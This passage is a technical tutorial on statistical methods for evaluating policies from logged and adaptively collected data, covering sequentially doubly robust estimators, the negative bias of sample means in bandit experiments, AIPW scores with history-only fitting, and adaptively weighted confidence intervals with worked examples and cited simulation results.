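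None of this helps if the target policy would reach states that the log never covers. In that case, van der Laan and Kallus count rewards only up to the first uncovered state and action. If rewards cannot be negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value, and the share of visits that remains shows how much of the policy we can evaluate from the log. For a policy that might be harmful, a lower bound is probably more useful than an extrapolation.

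### What "either model" means with many models

With ten steps there are ten dropout models and ten outcome regressions. In Bang and Robins's procedure, "either model is correct" means that either all the dropout models are correct or all the regressions are. The regressions can be incompatible, meaning that no single distribution of the data satisfies them all. Bang and Robins do not see this as a practical drawback, since each regression may still be a good approximation.

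Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, write the remaining bias of the cross-fitted estimator as a sum with one term per step, each the product of the propensity error and the action-value error at that step. Judging by this formula, it seems enough for the propensity model to be right at some steps and the outcome model at the others.

Having one model of the right form at each visit is not always enough, because each outcome regression is fitted to the predictions of the one after it. In the dropout example, suppose the second-visit outcome model leaves out health and predicts 0.615 for everyone, while the second-visit dropout model is correct. At the first visit, the outcome model has the right form, since everyone looks alike, but the dropout model gives a 0.5 chance of returning instead of 0.8. The first-visit outcome regression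 is fitted to predictions of 0.615, so it also predicts 0.615, and the wrong dropout model overcorrects that error. The estimate is 0.551 instead of 0.575.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation*, set out the guarantees for τ steps:

- Longitudinal TMLE, which fits all the regressions and then corrects them, is consistent if there is some step up to which all the propensity models are right and after which all the outcome models are right. This gives τ + 1 chances.
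- A sequentially doubly robust estimator is consistent if at least one of the two models is right at each step, in any order. This gives 2^τ chances.

For ten steps, that is 11 chances compared with 1,024. This comparison overstates the practical difference, because models that leave out the same variable tend to fail together.

Luedtke, Sofrygin and colleagues defined the stronger property in *Sequential Double Robustness in Right-Censored Longitudinal Models* (2017). One way to obtain it is to correct the predictions before passing them back to the earlier regression. In the example, the second-visit score is 0.615 plus the prediction error divided by the correct chance of returning. These scores average 0.575 over the 800 people who attended. The first-visit regression therefore predicts 0.575 for everyone, which leaves no error for the wrong dropout model to magnify. The outcome model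 at each step only has to fit these corrected targets, so it can be right even if a later outcome model is wrong.

Correcting at every step puts products of inverse propensities into the regression targets, which can make the targets very noisy. Longitudinal TMLE is more stable.

Standard errors work as before if each fold contains whole records rather than single visits, but the condition on the product of the two models' errors now applies to the sum of these products over the steps. Kim and colleagues also consider policies that are not allowed to use everything in the log, such as a clinical tool that cannot use patients' socioeconomic status. The numerator of the ratio should then be the new policy's probability given the restricted information, and the denominator should be the logging probability given the full record. Deleting the forbidden variables from the log would generally bias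 the estimate.

### A comparison over 15 and 20 steps

Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches in a neural network called D³-Net. They train its outcome regressions on corrected targets, but for the final estimate they drop those corrections and apply longitudinal TMLE instead. They tested it on measurements from real intensive-care patients, with simulated treatments and outcomes so that the truth was known. Each dataset had 1,000 patients, and some variables both affected treatment and were affected by it. The table shows the root mean squared error averaged over four treatment sequences: never, always, early only and late only.

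| Method | When it corrects the regressions | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward regression, combined standard learners | Never | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Longitudinal TMLE, combined standard learners | At the end | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| DeepLTMLE | At the end | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepACE | During training | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| IGC-Net | Never | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D³-Net | During training and at the end | 0.2 | 0.2 |

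D³-Net was the most accurate overall, and removing its corrected targets reduced its accuracy most over long sequences. But IGC-Net, which makes no correction, was more accurate than two neural networks that do. The quality of the outcome model evidently mattered at least as much as double robustness. Chen and colleagues did not test their corrections on IGC-Net's design.

They also had to cap the product of inverse propensities at 20 during training. If each treatment were assigned by a coin flip, the product would exceed that cap after five steps. A lower cap reduced variance but increased bias, and the choice of cap mattered more as the sequences grew longer.

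## Estimating a mean when earlier results decided what was sampled next

In the methods for several steps, a patient's treatment could depend on that patient's own past, but not on other patients' results. Many trials and websites let earlier results influence what later people receive. A bandit algorithm tries several options (the actions of earlier sections) and gradually favours those that have done well. The people may still be independent draws from one population, but their records are not independent, because each choice depends on the records of earlier people.

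Favouring promising options means fewer people get the worse ones, but it also distorts the simplest estimate of how good each option is, the average of its observed outcomes.

### Lucky and unlucky starts

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of two equally good treatments. The first half of the participants receive either one with equal probability. In the second half, 90 percent receive whichever treatment has the higher average so far.

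With 100 participants, each treatment starts with about 25 results. A treatment that is ahead by luck gets about 45 more, so its first 25 results make up 36 percent (25/70) of its final average. A treatment that is behind by bad luck gets about 5 more, so its first 25 make up 83 percent (25/30). Later results therefore dilute a lucky start more than an unlucky one, and over many repetitions both treatments' averages are too low. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the bias is about −0.03, roughly a fifth of a standard error.

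Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under two conditions:

- **Exploit.** Hold fixed the other options' results, the number of draws from this option and any random numbers the algorithm uses. If the algorithm would pick the option with a lower average, it would also pick it with a higher one.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the algorithm does not pick an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

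After any fixed number of rounds, the expected sample average of each option is then at most its true mean. They are equal only if the number of draws from an option does not depend on that option's results. With two options, the first condition is enough.

Common algorithms satisfy both conditions. The greedy algorithm always picks the option with the highest average so far, and ε-greedy does the same except for a small share of random picks. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each average that is larger for options with few draws. In simulations with 8 to 40 rounds and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, Nie and colleagues found biases between −0.25 and −0.37. For ε-greedy, the bias nearly disappeared in long experiments. For the greedy algorithm, it was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds, because a few bad results can permanently stop an option from being picked.

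### Three rounds with two options

Their smallest example can be worked by hand. Two options give outcomes of 0 or 1, each with a true mean of 0.5. The algorithm draws once from each option, and in round 3 it draws from the leader, with ties going to option 1. The four possible starts are equally likely:

| First draw, option 1 | First draw, option 2 | Round 3 goes to | Expected final average of option 1 |
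|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Option 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | Option 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | Option 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | Option 2 | 0 |

The expected average for option 1 is 1.75/4 = 0.4375. All of the bias comes from the last row. If round 3 had also gone to option 1 in that row, the entry would have been 0.25 and the expected average 0.5. For options with means μ₁ and μ₂, the bias of option 1 is −½·μ₁(1 − μ₁)·μ₂.

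Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that holds for any algorithm. If N is the number of draws from an option,

bias of the average = −Cov(average, N) / E(N).

The formula follows from the expected sum of an option's outcomes, which is μ·E(N) because each new draw has mean μ whatever the earlier results were. The sum is also N times the average, so E(N × average) = μ·E(N). Subtracting E(N)·E(average) from both sides gives the formula. In the example, the covariance is 0.109 and E(N) is 1.75, which again gives −0.0625.

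Shin and colleagues call the negative-bias result misleading for practitioners because it applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. If someone draws from two options in turn and stops at the first success of option 1, whose true mean is 0.5, the expected average of option 1 is 0.69. Choosing which option to report also raises the expected average. In the three-round example, each option's average has an expectation of 0.4375, but the higher of the two has an expectation of 0.6875. A company that launches the winner of a bandit experiment may therefore find that it performs worse than its average in the experiment, even though each option's average, on its own, tends to be too low.

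### Repairing the example

AIPW needs a nonzero chance of observing the option whose mean it estimates. If round 3 picks the leader with probability 0.9 and the other option with probability 0.1, the expected plain average for option 1 becomes 0.45. A little randomness therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Now use the first draw from option 1, call it Y₁, as the prediction for round 3. The round-3 score is Y₁ if the algorithm picks option 2, and Y₁ + (Y₃ − Y₁)/π₃ if it picks option 1, where π₃ is 0.9 if option 1 leads and 0.1 if it trails. Given the first two draws, the expected score is

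Y₁ + π₃·(0.5 − Y₁)/π₃ = 0.5.

This holds for all four starts, so the average of Y₁ and the round-3 score has an expectation of exactly 0.5. (Round 2 always goes to option 2, so it contributes nothing to the estimate for option 1.)

This estimate can be far too large. Suppose option 1 drew 0 and option 2 drew 1, so option 1 was trailing. If the algorithm still picks option 1 next and it draws 1, the score is 0 + 1/0.1 = 10 and the estimate is 5, although the mean cannot exceed 1. This happens in one of every 80 experiments on average, and these rare overestimates offset the low estimates from experiments in which option 1 started badly and was not sampled again.

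| Estimate of option 1's mean | Expected value | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| First draw only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AIPW, first draw as prediction | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| AIPW, prediction fixed at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With so little data, the correction increases the typical error, and ignoring round 3 would be better. Nie and colleagues similarly found that in short ε-greedy experiments, plain weighting had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the plain average. Unbiasedness matters more in long experiments, or when someone will average the results of many short ones.

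### Why the scores are unbiased in general

The argument for round 3 works for every round. Let Hₜ₋₁ be the history before round t, and πₜ(a | x) the probability, given that history, of taking action a in context x. Let m̂ₜ₋₁ be an outcome model fitted only to the history. The score for action a is

Γₜ = m̂ₜ₋₁(Xₜ, a) + (1{Aₜ = a}/πₜ(a | Xₜ))·(Yₜ − m̂ₜ₋₁(Xₜ, a)),

where 1{Aₜ = a} is 1 if the algorithm took action a and 0 otherwise.

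1. Condition on the history and the current context. The prediction and the propensity are then fixed numbers, however complicated the calculations that produced them.
2. The algorithm takes action a with probability πₜ(a | Xₜ), and its random choice is unrelated to the outcome that a would bring. The second term therefore averages m(Xₜ, a) − m̂ₜ₋₁(Xₜ, a), and the score averages m(Xₜ, a).
3. Average over the contexts, whose distribution does not depend on the history. The score has mean μ given any history.
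4. Average over histories. Every score has mean μ, and so does (1/T)·ΣΓₜ.

Hadad and colleagues stress that the divisor T is fixed, whereas the plain average divides by the number of draws from the option, which depends on earlier random results. For the same reason, the proof does not cover an experiment that stops when the results look good, or an option chosen for having the highest estimate. The same argument applies to the score for a target policy.

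The prediction "need not be a good one", as Hadad and colleagues put it, because a bad prediction affects only the variance. The deviations Γₜ − μ form a martingale difference sequence, so they are uncorrelated across rounds, and the variance of the estimate is the sum of their variances divided by T². Bibaut and Kallus (2024) explain in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* that the estimate may not be close to normally distributed even in a large sample.

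Outcomes may also drift over time. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) simulates 200 rounds in which the outcomes in round t average t for one option and 2t for the other. After 50 rounds of even assignment, the leading option gets 80 percent of assignments. The true means over all 200 rounds are 100.5 and 201, but the plain averages would be about 80 and 217, because the better option gets more of the later, higher outcomes. Inverse probability weighting appeared unbiased in the simulation, because each score, given the history, is right on average for its own round, which makes the average of the scores right on average for all the rounds together.

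### Three ways to break it

**Later data enter the prediction.** Suppose the analyst in the three-round example predicts round 3 with the final average of option 1 instead of its first draw. That average includes the round-3 outcome whenever the algorithm picks option 1 in that round, which lowers the expected estimate from 0.5 to 0.475.

Ordinary cross-fitting does not solve the problem, because it predicts early rounds with models fitted to later ones, and the later rounds depend on the early outcomes. For example, an option may have few later records because it started badly. Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, therefore fit the model for each round to earlier rounds only. Kato, Yasui and McAlinn (2021), in *The Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, call this adaptive fitting. The first rounds have few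 or no earlier rounds to fit a model to, so they need a prediction fixed in advance, such as zero or a guess based on older data. The proof holds for any model that uses only past data, so an analyst can refit every few hundred rounds to save computing time.

The score for each round must use the propensity that was in force in that round, but an analyst may not have a log of it. In the example, an analyst who knows only that the algorithm picks option 1 in 70 percent of third rounds might use 0.7 for every history. The expected estimate is then 0.43, which is further from the truth than the plain average.

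If the algorithm and the full history were saved, an analyst can sometimes reconstruct the propensities. Thompson sampling, for example, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The software draws a random value for each option and picks the option with the highest, so it may never calculate these probabilities. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (2025) derives exact expressions for them that are quick to compute under several common models.

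**The algorithm is deterministic.** If round 3 always goes to the leader, the propensity of option 1 is either 1 or 0. When it is 1, the score is the observed outcome, and when it is 0, the score is the prediction. The repaired estimate is then identical to the plain average, so its expectation is still 0.4375. UCB algorithms have the same problem in every round, because the history completely determines their choice.

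Some methods use a substitute for the missing randomness. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) compares people close to the boundary where a deterministic rule switches from one action to another, but the result relies on those people alone. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias in existing estimators for ranked lists and uses the randomness in users' clicks.

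Someone who can still change the experiment has better choices. Nie and colleagues consider drawing twice whenever the algorithm picks an option. The algorithm sees only the first draw, and the mean is estimated from the second. This estimate is unbiased even if the algorithm is deterministic, but with the total number of draws fixed, the method raised the mean squared error by up to 35 percent in their tests. They also add random noise to the algorithm's choices and estimate the mean by maximising the likelihood of the data given those choices. This removed at least 82 percent of the bias and lowered the mean squared error in every test, but the analyst must know the selection rule and the form of the outcome distribution. The simplest precaution is probably to give every option a small chance of selection in every round and to log that chance.

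### Predictions from an online learner

History-only fitting turns the choice of outcome model into a problem of learning as the data arrive. Lee and Ma relate the quality of that learning to the error of the estimate. For a single action a and known propensities, their bound is

mean squared error ≤ (1/T)·{ v² + (1/T)·Σₜ E[(m̂ₜ₋₁(Xₜ, a) − m(Xₜ, a))²/πₜ(a | Xₜ)] }.

Here v² is the average variance of a score with perfect predictions, which no model can reduce. The other term is the average squared prediction error, with more weight on rounds where the action was unlikely. Predictions that are poor only in the first few rounds therefore add little to this term, unless the action had a very small propensity in those rounds.

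An online learner predicts, sees the result, updates its model and repeats. Lee and Ma charge it a loss of (Yₜ − prediction)²/πₜ² in each round where the algorithm took action a. This is close to the weight of (1 − π)/π² that Farajtabar and colleagues used to fit a reward model for precision. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single function in its class, chosen with hindsight. The bound then becomes

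mean squared error ≤ (1/T)·{ v² + expected regret/T + approximation error },

where the approximation error is the smallest weighted error of any function in the class. If the regret grows more slowly than T, only the approximation error remains on top of v² in the long run.

Online gradient descent, which moves the predictions a small step after each round to reduce the latest loss, has a regret of at most a constant times √T, but the constant can be large. In the running example with two advertisements, where v² is 0.74 and no propensity is below 0.2, the guarantee limits the regret term to 3 after 10,000 rounds and 0.3 after a million. Learners should do much better than this worst case in practice, so the bound is more useful for choosing a loss function than for predicting the error of a particular study.

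Lee and Ma also prove that no estimator, even one that uses the known propensities, can improve on v²/T by more than a constant factor in the worst case near the truth. They assume that the logging probabilities stay within a fixed factor of those of some policy that ignores the history. Algorithms that nearly abandon an option violate this assumption. If an algorithm samples an option only a few times and then drops it, collecting more data from the other options will not reveal the dropped option's mean.

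### When estimated propensities beat the true ones

Kato and colleagues studied the case where the propensities must also be estimated from the history. They assume that the logging policy converges over time and that the policy ratios and rewards are bounded. The estimate is then doubly robust. For it to have its usual large-sample distribution, the product of the two models' errors must meet the same condition as with independent data.

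Their surprising result was that estimated propensities often gave lower errors than the true ones, which they call a paradox. In one test they turned a set of handwritten digits into a bandit problem with 1,000 rounds and a UCB algorithm. The root mean squared errors were:

| Weight on the UCB algorithm's choice | AIPW, estimated propensities | AIPW, true propensities | Weighting, true propensities | Prediction alone |
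|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.046 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.232 |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.249 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.299 |

The advantage was large when the adaptive algorithm had the most influence and disappeared when it had little. Each figure is based on only ten trials. AIPW with true propensities also did worse than plain weighting in every row, perhaps because models fitted to the first few rounds predicted badly.

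A similar effect occurs with independent data, but for a different reason. When 420 cases of the first kind in the running example responded instead of the expected 400, weighting by the true propensity overcounted them. Weighting by the observed share, 420/500 or 0.84, would have counted them correctly. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that propensities estimated from the same data often give more accurate results than the true ones because they correct this kind of sampling error. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) showed that estimated propensities act like an added outcome model. They lower the variance of weighting in large samples but increase its bias in small ones. A doubly robust estimator with a correct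 outcome model gains nothing from them because it already makes the same adjustment.

This does not explain the results of Kato and colleagues very well. They fit each round's propensity model without that round's action, so the model can't correct the sampling error in that action. They also point out that AIPW has the same large-sample variance with true and estimated propensities. They attribute their results to instability in the true propensities, which jump around and can come close to zero before a bandit algorithm settles down. A fitted model smooths out these jumps, and the analyst can keep its early values moderate, for example by setting them to 0.5.

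The three-round example supports this explanation. Using a propensity of 0.7 for every history biases the estimate, giving it an expectation of 0.43, but lowers the root mean squared error from 0.65 to 0.42. No estimate can reach 5, because no weight exceeds 1/0.7. Like clipping, this method accepts bias to reduce variance, and averaging many such experiments would not remove the bias. Kato and colleagues avoid lasting bias by requiring the fitted propensities to approach the true ones. An analyst who has logged propensities could reasonably report both estimates. A large difference between them suggests that a few rounds with tiny propensities dominate the unbiased one.

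### How large the bias is under standard algorithms

Researchers seldom measure the bias of their estimates after adaptive experiments. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research and biostatistics. Of the 35 for which bias was relevant, eight evaluated it numerically, whereas 26 of the 32 for which statistical power was relevant did so for power.

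For UCB algorithms, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the size of the bias in long experiments. These algorithms pick the option with the highest value of

average so far + f/√(number of draws),

where f grows slowly with the number of rounds. In the standard version, UCB1, f is √(2·log t) at round t. After T rounds, the bias of an option with n draws and outcome standard deviation σ is approximately

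−2σ²·c / (f·√n).

The factor c is 1 for an option that is worse than the best, and 1 − 1/k for each of k options tied for best. A single best option (k = 1) therefore has c = 0, and its bias is of a smaller order.

The covariance formula of Shin and colleagues explains this. Suppose an option's average is one standard error, σ/√n, too high. The algorithm keeps drawing from it until the bonus has shrunk by the same amount, which takes about 2σn/f extra draws. The covariance between the average and the number of draws, divided by n, is therefore about 2σ²/(f·√n). Tied options share a fixed number of rounds, which limits how many extra draws any one of them can get. A single best option already receives nearly all the rounds, so chance errors in its average hardly change its number of draws.

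For outcomes of 0 or 1 and a million rounds of UCB1, the formula gives:

| Option | Approximate draws | Bias | Bias in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two tied at 0.5 | 500,000 | −0.00007 | −0.10 |
| Mean 0.3, when the best is 0.5 | 700 | −0.003 | −0.17 |

After 1,000 rounds, the bias of a tied option would be −0.003, or −0.13 standard errors. A thousand times as much data shrinks the bias about 45-fold but hardly changes its ratio to the standard error, because f grows slowly. For the worse option, the small number of draws limits the estimate more than the bias does.

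A larger f reduces the bias by making the algorithm explore more and react less to luck, but it also makes the algorithm choose worse options more often. Wang and colleagues show that the total reward lost this way grows like f², while the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks like 1/f. Halving that bias therefore multiplies the lost reward by about four.

These results assume that the number of times the algorithm draws each option becomes predictable in long experiments, which excludes Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. They also assume that the gaps between options stay fixed as the experiment grows. Wang and colleagues conjecture that options very close to the best behave like tied ones, but have not proved it. In principle, an analyst could add the estimated bias back to the average, which would help with deterministic algorithms, where propensities are no use. But the correction depends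 on how many options are tied for best, which may still be unclear after the experiment.

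## Confidence intervals from adaptively collected data

The scores in the last section average to the true mean no matter how the algorithm makes its choices. The usual confidence interval for independent data also relies on the estimate being approximately normal, which may not hold after an adaptive experiment, however large the sample.

### Precision that depends on early luck

Hadad and colleagues use a two-stage trial of equally good treatments to demonstrate the problem. The treatment that is ahead at the halfway point goes to 90 percent of later participants.

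Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the predictions are accurate. Given the history, a treatment's score in round t then has variance 1/πₜ. This is 2 in the first half. In the second half, it is 1.1 for the treatment that led at the halfway point and 10 for the one that trailed. With 10,000 participants, the average score has a standard error of 0.012 for the leading treatment and 0.024 for the trailing one. Because the treatments are equally good, which standard error applies to each depends only on chance.

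Luck also shifts the estimate, because a treatment that is ahead has probably had results slightly better than its true value. Its estimates then centre 0.006 above the true value and lie close together. When the treatment is behind, they centre 0.006 below and are much more spread out. The two shifts cancel, so the estimate is unbiased, but its distribution is a mixture with a long lower tail, even in simulated trials with a million participants.

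In this mild example, the usual 95 percent interval still contains the true mean about 95 percent of the time, because the standard error computed from the scores reflects the luck. But among trials in which the treatment led, 4.7 percent of the intervals lie entirely above the true mean and only 0.3 percent lie entirely below it. Someone who used the lower limit to argue that the leading treatment beats some standard would be wrong nearly twice as often as the nominal rate of 2.5 percent.

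The interval can fail much more badly if propensities keep falling. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* tests this over 200 rounds with the drifting outcomes described earlier. After round 50, the trailing option's propensity falls at one of four rates. The table shows how the usual interval performed around the plain weighting estimate of the difference between the options.

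| Trailing option's propensity | Propensity at round 200 | Coverage of a 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−0.3) | 0.20 | 94.9% | 96 |
| t^(−0.5) | 0.07 | 94.5% | 127 |
| t^(−0.7) | 0.02 | 88.6% | 186 |
| t^(−0.9) | 0.008 | 75.4% | 263 |

The intervals become wider but miss the true mean more often. At the fastest rate, the trailing option is drawn only about twice on average in the last 150 rounds, and in roughly one experiment in nine it isn't drawn at all. When that happens, plain weighting counts its outcomes in those rounds as zero and estimates its mean at about 6, although the true mean is 100.5.

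### The accumulated variance has to settle

The central limit theorem for independent data does not apply here, but there is a version for martingale difference sequences. It has two main conditions. No single round may dominate the sum, and the accumulated conditional variance must settle. For equally weighted scores with accurate predictions, settling means that

(Σ 1/πₜ) ÷ E(Σ 1/πₜ) → 1.

In other words, the total noise must be about the same in every long run of the experiment. In the two-stage trial, the ratio is about 0.4 when the treatment leads and 1.6 when it trails, regardless of the number of participants. This happens even though no propensity in the trial is below 0.1, so a lower limit on the propensities isn't enough to prevent it.

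The ratio would settle if one treatment were clearly better. With 10,000 participants and a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the better treatment would lead at the halfway point in all but about one in 5,000 trials, so nearly all would have the same propensities. With a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, it would lead in only 64 percent of trials. An analyst doesn't know the difference in advance, and many adaptive experiments end soon after the best option becomes clear. Hadad and colleagues therefore argue for a method that works whether or not the propensities settle.

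### Weighting each round's score

Their remedy is to give each score a weight hₜ that depends only on the history. The estimate and its estimated variance are

μ̂_h = Σ hₜ·Γₜ / Σ hₜ,

V̂_h = Σ hₜ²·(Γₜ − μ̂_h)² / (Σ hₜ)²,

and the 95 percent interval is μ̂_h ± 1.96·√V̂_h.

The simplest choice is hₜ = √πₜ, which Luedtke and van der Laan had used in 2016 for a different problem. A round with propensity 0.01 gets a tenth of the weight of a round with propensity 1. If an outcome in the low-propensity round is 0.5 above its prediction, dividing by the propensity turns this into 50, and the weight reduces it to 5. In general, a score has conditional standard deviation σ/√πₜ, so multiplying by √πₜ gives σ in every round. Each round therefore adds the same variance, and the total variance no longer depends on chance.

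The table compares three sets of weights in the two-stage trial with 10,000 participants.

| Weight | Σ hₜ²/πₜ if the treatment led | Σ hₜ²/πₜ if it trailed | Standard error if it led | Standard error if it trailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15,600 | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 0.0245 |
| √πₜ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0121 | 0.0195 |
| πₜ | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0.0120 | 0.0183 |

With square-root weights, the standard error still depends on chance, so the estimate still has a mixture distribution. But the error divided by the standard error becomes normal, which is enough to construct a confidence interval.

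The weighted estimate is slightly biased because the sum of its weights is random. In a trial with 100 participants, it is about 0.015 too low on average, around half the bias of the plain average. In large samples, its intervals miss the true mean equally often on each side, whereas those of the unbiased estimate miss more often on one side.

To compare two options, the analyst can weight each option's scores separately, subtract one estimate from the other, and add their variances to get the variance of the difference. Adding variances was wrong for independent data with contexts because both estimates shared the variation between contexts. Without contexts, that shared variation is absent, and no round reveals both options' outcomes. The theorem for this method has some technical conditions, including that the ratio of the two variances converges. Another method is to weight the difference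 between the two scores in each round, but Hadad and colleagues found that separate weights gave more power.

### How fast propensities may fall

Weights can't make up for missing data. For the intervals to be valid in large samples, Hadad and colleagues require known propensities that satisfy

πₜ ≥ C·t^(−α), for some α below 1 and some positive constant C.

They also require that either the predictions converge to the option's true mean or the option's propensity converges to some limit. Without contexts, the average of the option's earlier outcomes is usually an adequate prediction.

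The limit on α excludes the algorithms that lose the least reward in the long run, because they choose an inferior option only about log T times in T rounds. It also excludes deterministic algorithms such as UCB.

Estimates also become less precise well before α reaches 1. If an option's propensity stays at the lower limit, its expected number of draws grows like T^(1−α), so the standard error of its estimated mean shrinks like T^(−(1−α)/2). A hundred times as much data cuts the standard error to a tenth when α = 0, but only to half when α = 0.7.

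### The two-point scheme

Square-root weights give valid intervals but not the narrowest ones. The variance of the weighted estimate is roughly proportional to (Σ hₜ²/πₜ)/(Σ hₜ)², which is smallest when hₜ is proportional to πₜ. But the accumulated variance is then random again, as the table shows.

Hadad and colleagues get close to the smaller variance while keeping the total fixed. They set Σ hₜ²/πₜ to 1 and treat it as a budget. In round t the analyst spends a share λₜ of what remains:

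hₜ²/πₜ = (1 − amount already spent)·λₜ.

The last round uses whatever is left, so the total is 1 in every experiment. Setting λₜ = 1/(T − t + 1) uses the same amount in each round and gives the square-root weights again.

It is better to spend more of the budget early on an option whose propensity is going to fall, because its later scores will be noisier. The two-point scheme considers two possible futures, one in which the option's propensity stays near 1 and one in which it falls as fast as the lower limit allows. It averages the best spending rates for the two, using the current propensity as the weight:

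λₜ = πₜ·1/(T − t + 1) + (1 − πₜ)·t^(−α) / {t^(−α) + (T^(1−α) − t^(1−α))/(1 − α)}.

This suits Thompson sampling, where πₜ is the current probability that the option is the best one. With α = 0.7, round 1,000 of 10,000 uses about 0.011 percent of an option's remaining budget if its propensity is near 1, and about 0.030 percent if it is near 0. If the guess about the future is wrong, the interval is wider than necessary but still valid.

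### Simulations with three options

Hadad and colleagues tested these methods on three options with outcomes distributed uniformly within 1 of their means. The means were all 1 with no signal; 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 with a weak signal; and 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 with a strong signal. They used a version of Thompson sampling to choose among the options for up to 100,000 rounds, keeping every propensity in round t at or above t^(−0.7)/3.

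| Method | Error of the estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Often the lowest, especially with a strong signal | Covers far too rarely with a weak signal or none |
| Unweighted AIPW | Very high for rarely drawn options | Very wide, and the normal approximation fails without a signal |
| Square-root weights | Lower than unweighted AIPW | Roughly correct coverage |
| Two-point weights | Lower still | Roughly correct coverage and narrower |

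The plain average was most biased for the worst option when the signal was weak. The algorithm typically drew from this option for a while and then dropped it after some bad results. With a strong signal, it dropped the option so early that bad luck had little influence on the decision.

The plain average has low error even with few draws. In the longest experiments with a strong signal, the worst option received only about 50 draws, and the average of 50 such outcomes has a standard error of about 0.08. For an option at the lower limit in every round, I calculate larger standard errors for the weighted estimates, about 0.14 with equal weights, 0.12 with square-root weights and 0.10 with weights close to those of the two-point scheme. An analyst who only wants a good estimate of the mean may therefore prefer the plain average, but one who needs an interval should use the weights. Reassuringly,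 the normal approximation worked with as few as 50 draws.

W-decorrelation, an earlier method by Deshpande and colleagues, also had correct coverage in these tests, but its error was usually much larger than the two-point scheme's.

### When propensities depend on the context

Square-root weights can make the estimate converge to the wrong value when the propensity differs between kinds of visitor. In the running example, the propensities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the square root of the first is twice that of the second, so visitors of the first kind would count twice as much as the others. The estimate would then converge to (2 × 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.67 instead of 0.60.

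Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, avoid this by choosing the weight before the visitor arrives. They estimate σₜ, the standard deviation of the round's score given the history, averaged over the possible contexts. They then weight each score by 1/σ̂ₜ, which gives a standard error of √T / Σ(1/σ̂ₜ).

Estimating σₜ is the hard part, because the policy changes every round and only one record comes from the current one. Bibaut and colleagues reuse the earlier records:

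1. For each earlier record, compute the score it would have had under the current propensities, using the outcome model fitted before that record.
2. Weight the record by the current propensity of its action divided by the propensity at the time.
3. Take the weighted average of the squared scores and subtract the square of their weighted average. The result is σ̂ₜ².

The outcome model has to converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The exploration requirement is stricter than before. Normality requires propensities that fall no faster than t^(−1/2), and the proof that σ̂ₜ is consistent requires them to fall at a rate of t^(−1/3) or slower, depending on how complicated the logging policies are.

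They tested the method on 57 classification data sets converted into bandit problems with 10,000 rounds. Its intervals had better coverage than those of five alternatives, including square-root weighting and prediction alone. The best of these alternatives was unweighted AIPW, and the method's advantage over it was largest when the target policy differed from the logging policy or the outcome model was poor. The test was severe because the ε-greedy algorithm was expected to make only about seven random choices in 10,000 rounds. However, each coverage figure comes from 64 repetitions, so its standard error is nearly 3 percentage points and 95 percent coverage is hard to distinguish from 90.

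Ruohan Zhan and colleagues, also in 2021, proposed weights that can vary by context as well as by round. These weights must be normalised separately within each context to avoid the bias in the example above, so that weight taken from a noisy round goes only to other rounds with similar visitors. This could help when the algorithm has abandoned an action for some visitors but still explores it for others. Their theory requires α to be below 1/2.

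Shen, Cai and Song (2021), in *Doubly Robust Interval Estimation for Optimal Policy Evaluation in Online Learning*, object that many common bandit algorithms explore less than these two methods assume. They estimate the value of the best policy while the algorithm is still learning it. Their doubly robust estimator models the probability that the algorithm departs from the action that currently looks best, and they derive how this probability behaves under UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. The method applies to algorithms that the other two exclude, but it assumes that the mean outcome is linear in known functions of the context.

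### Treating the outcomes as fixed

All these weighted methods assume that participants are independent draws from one unchanging population. *Design-based theory* instead treats every participant's potential outcomes as fixed numbers, so the only randomness is in the assignment of options. The target is then the mean for the people in the experiment.

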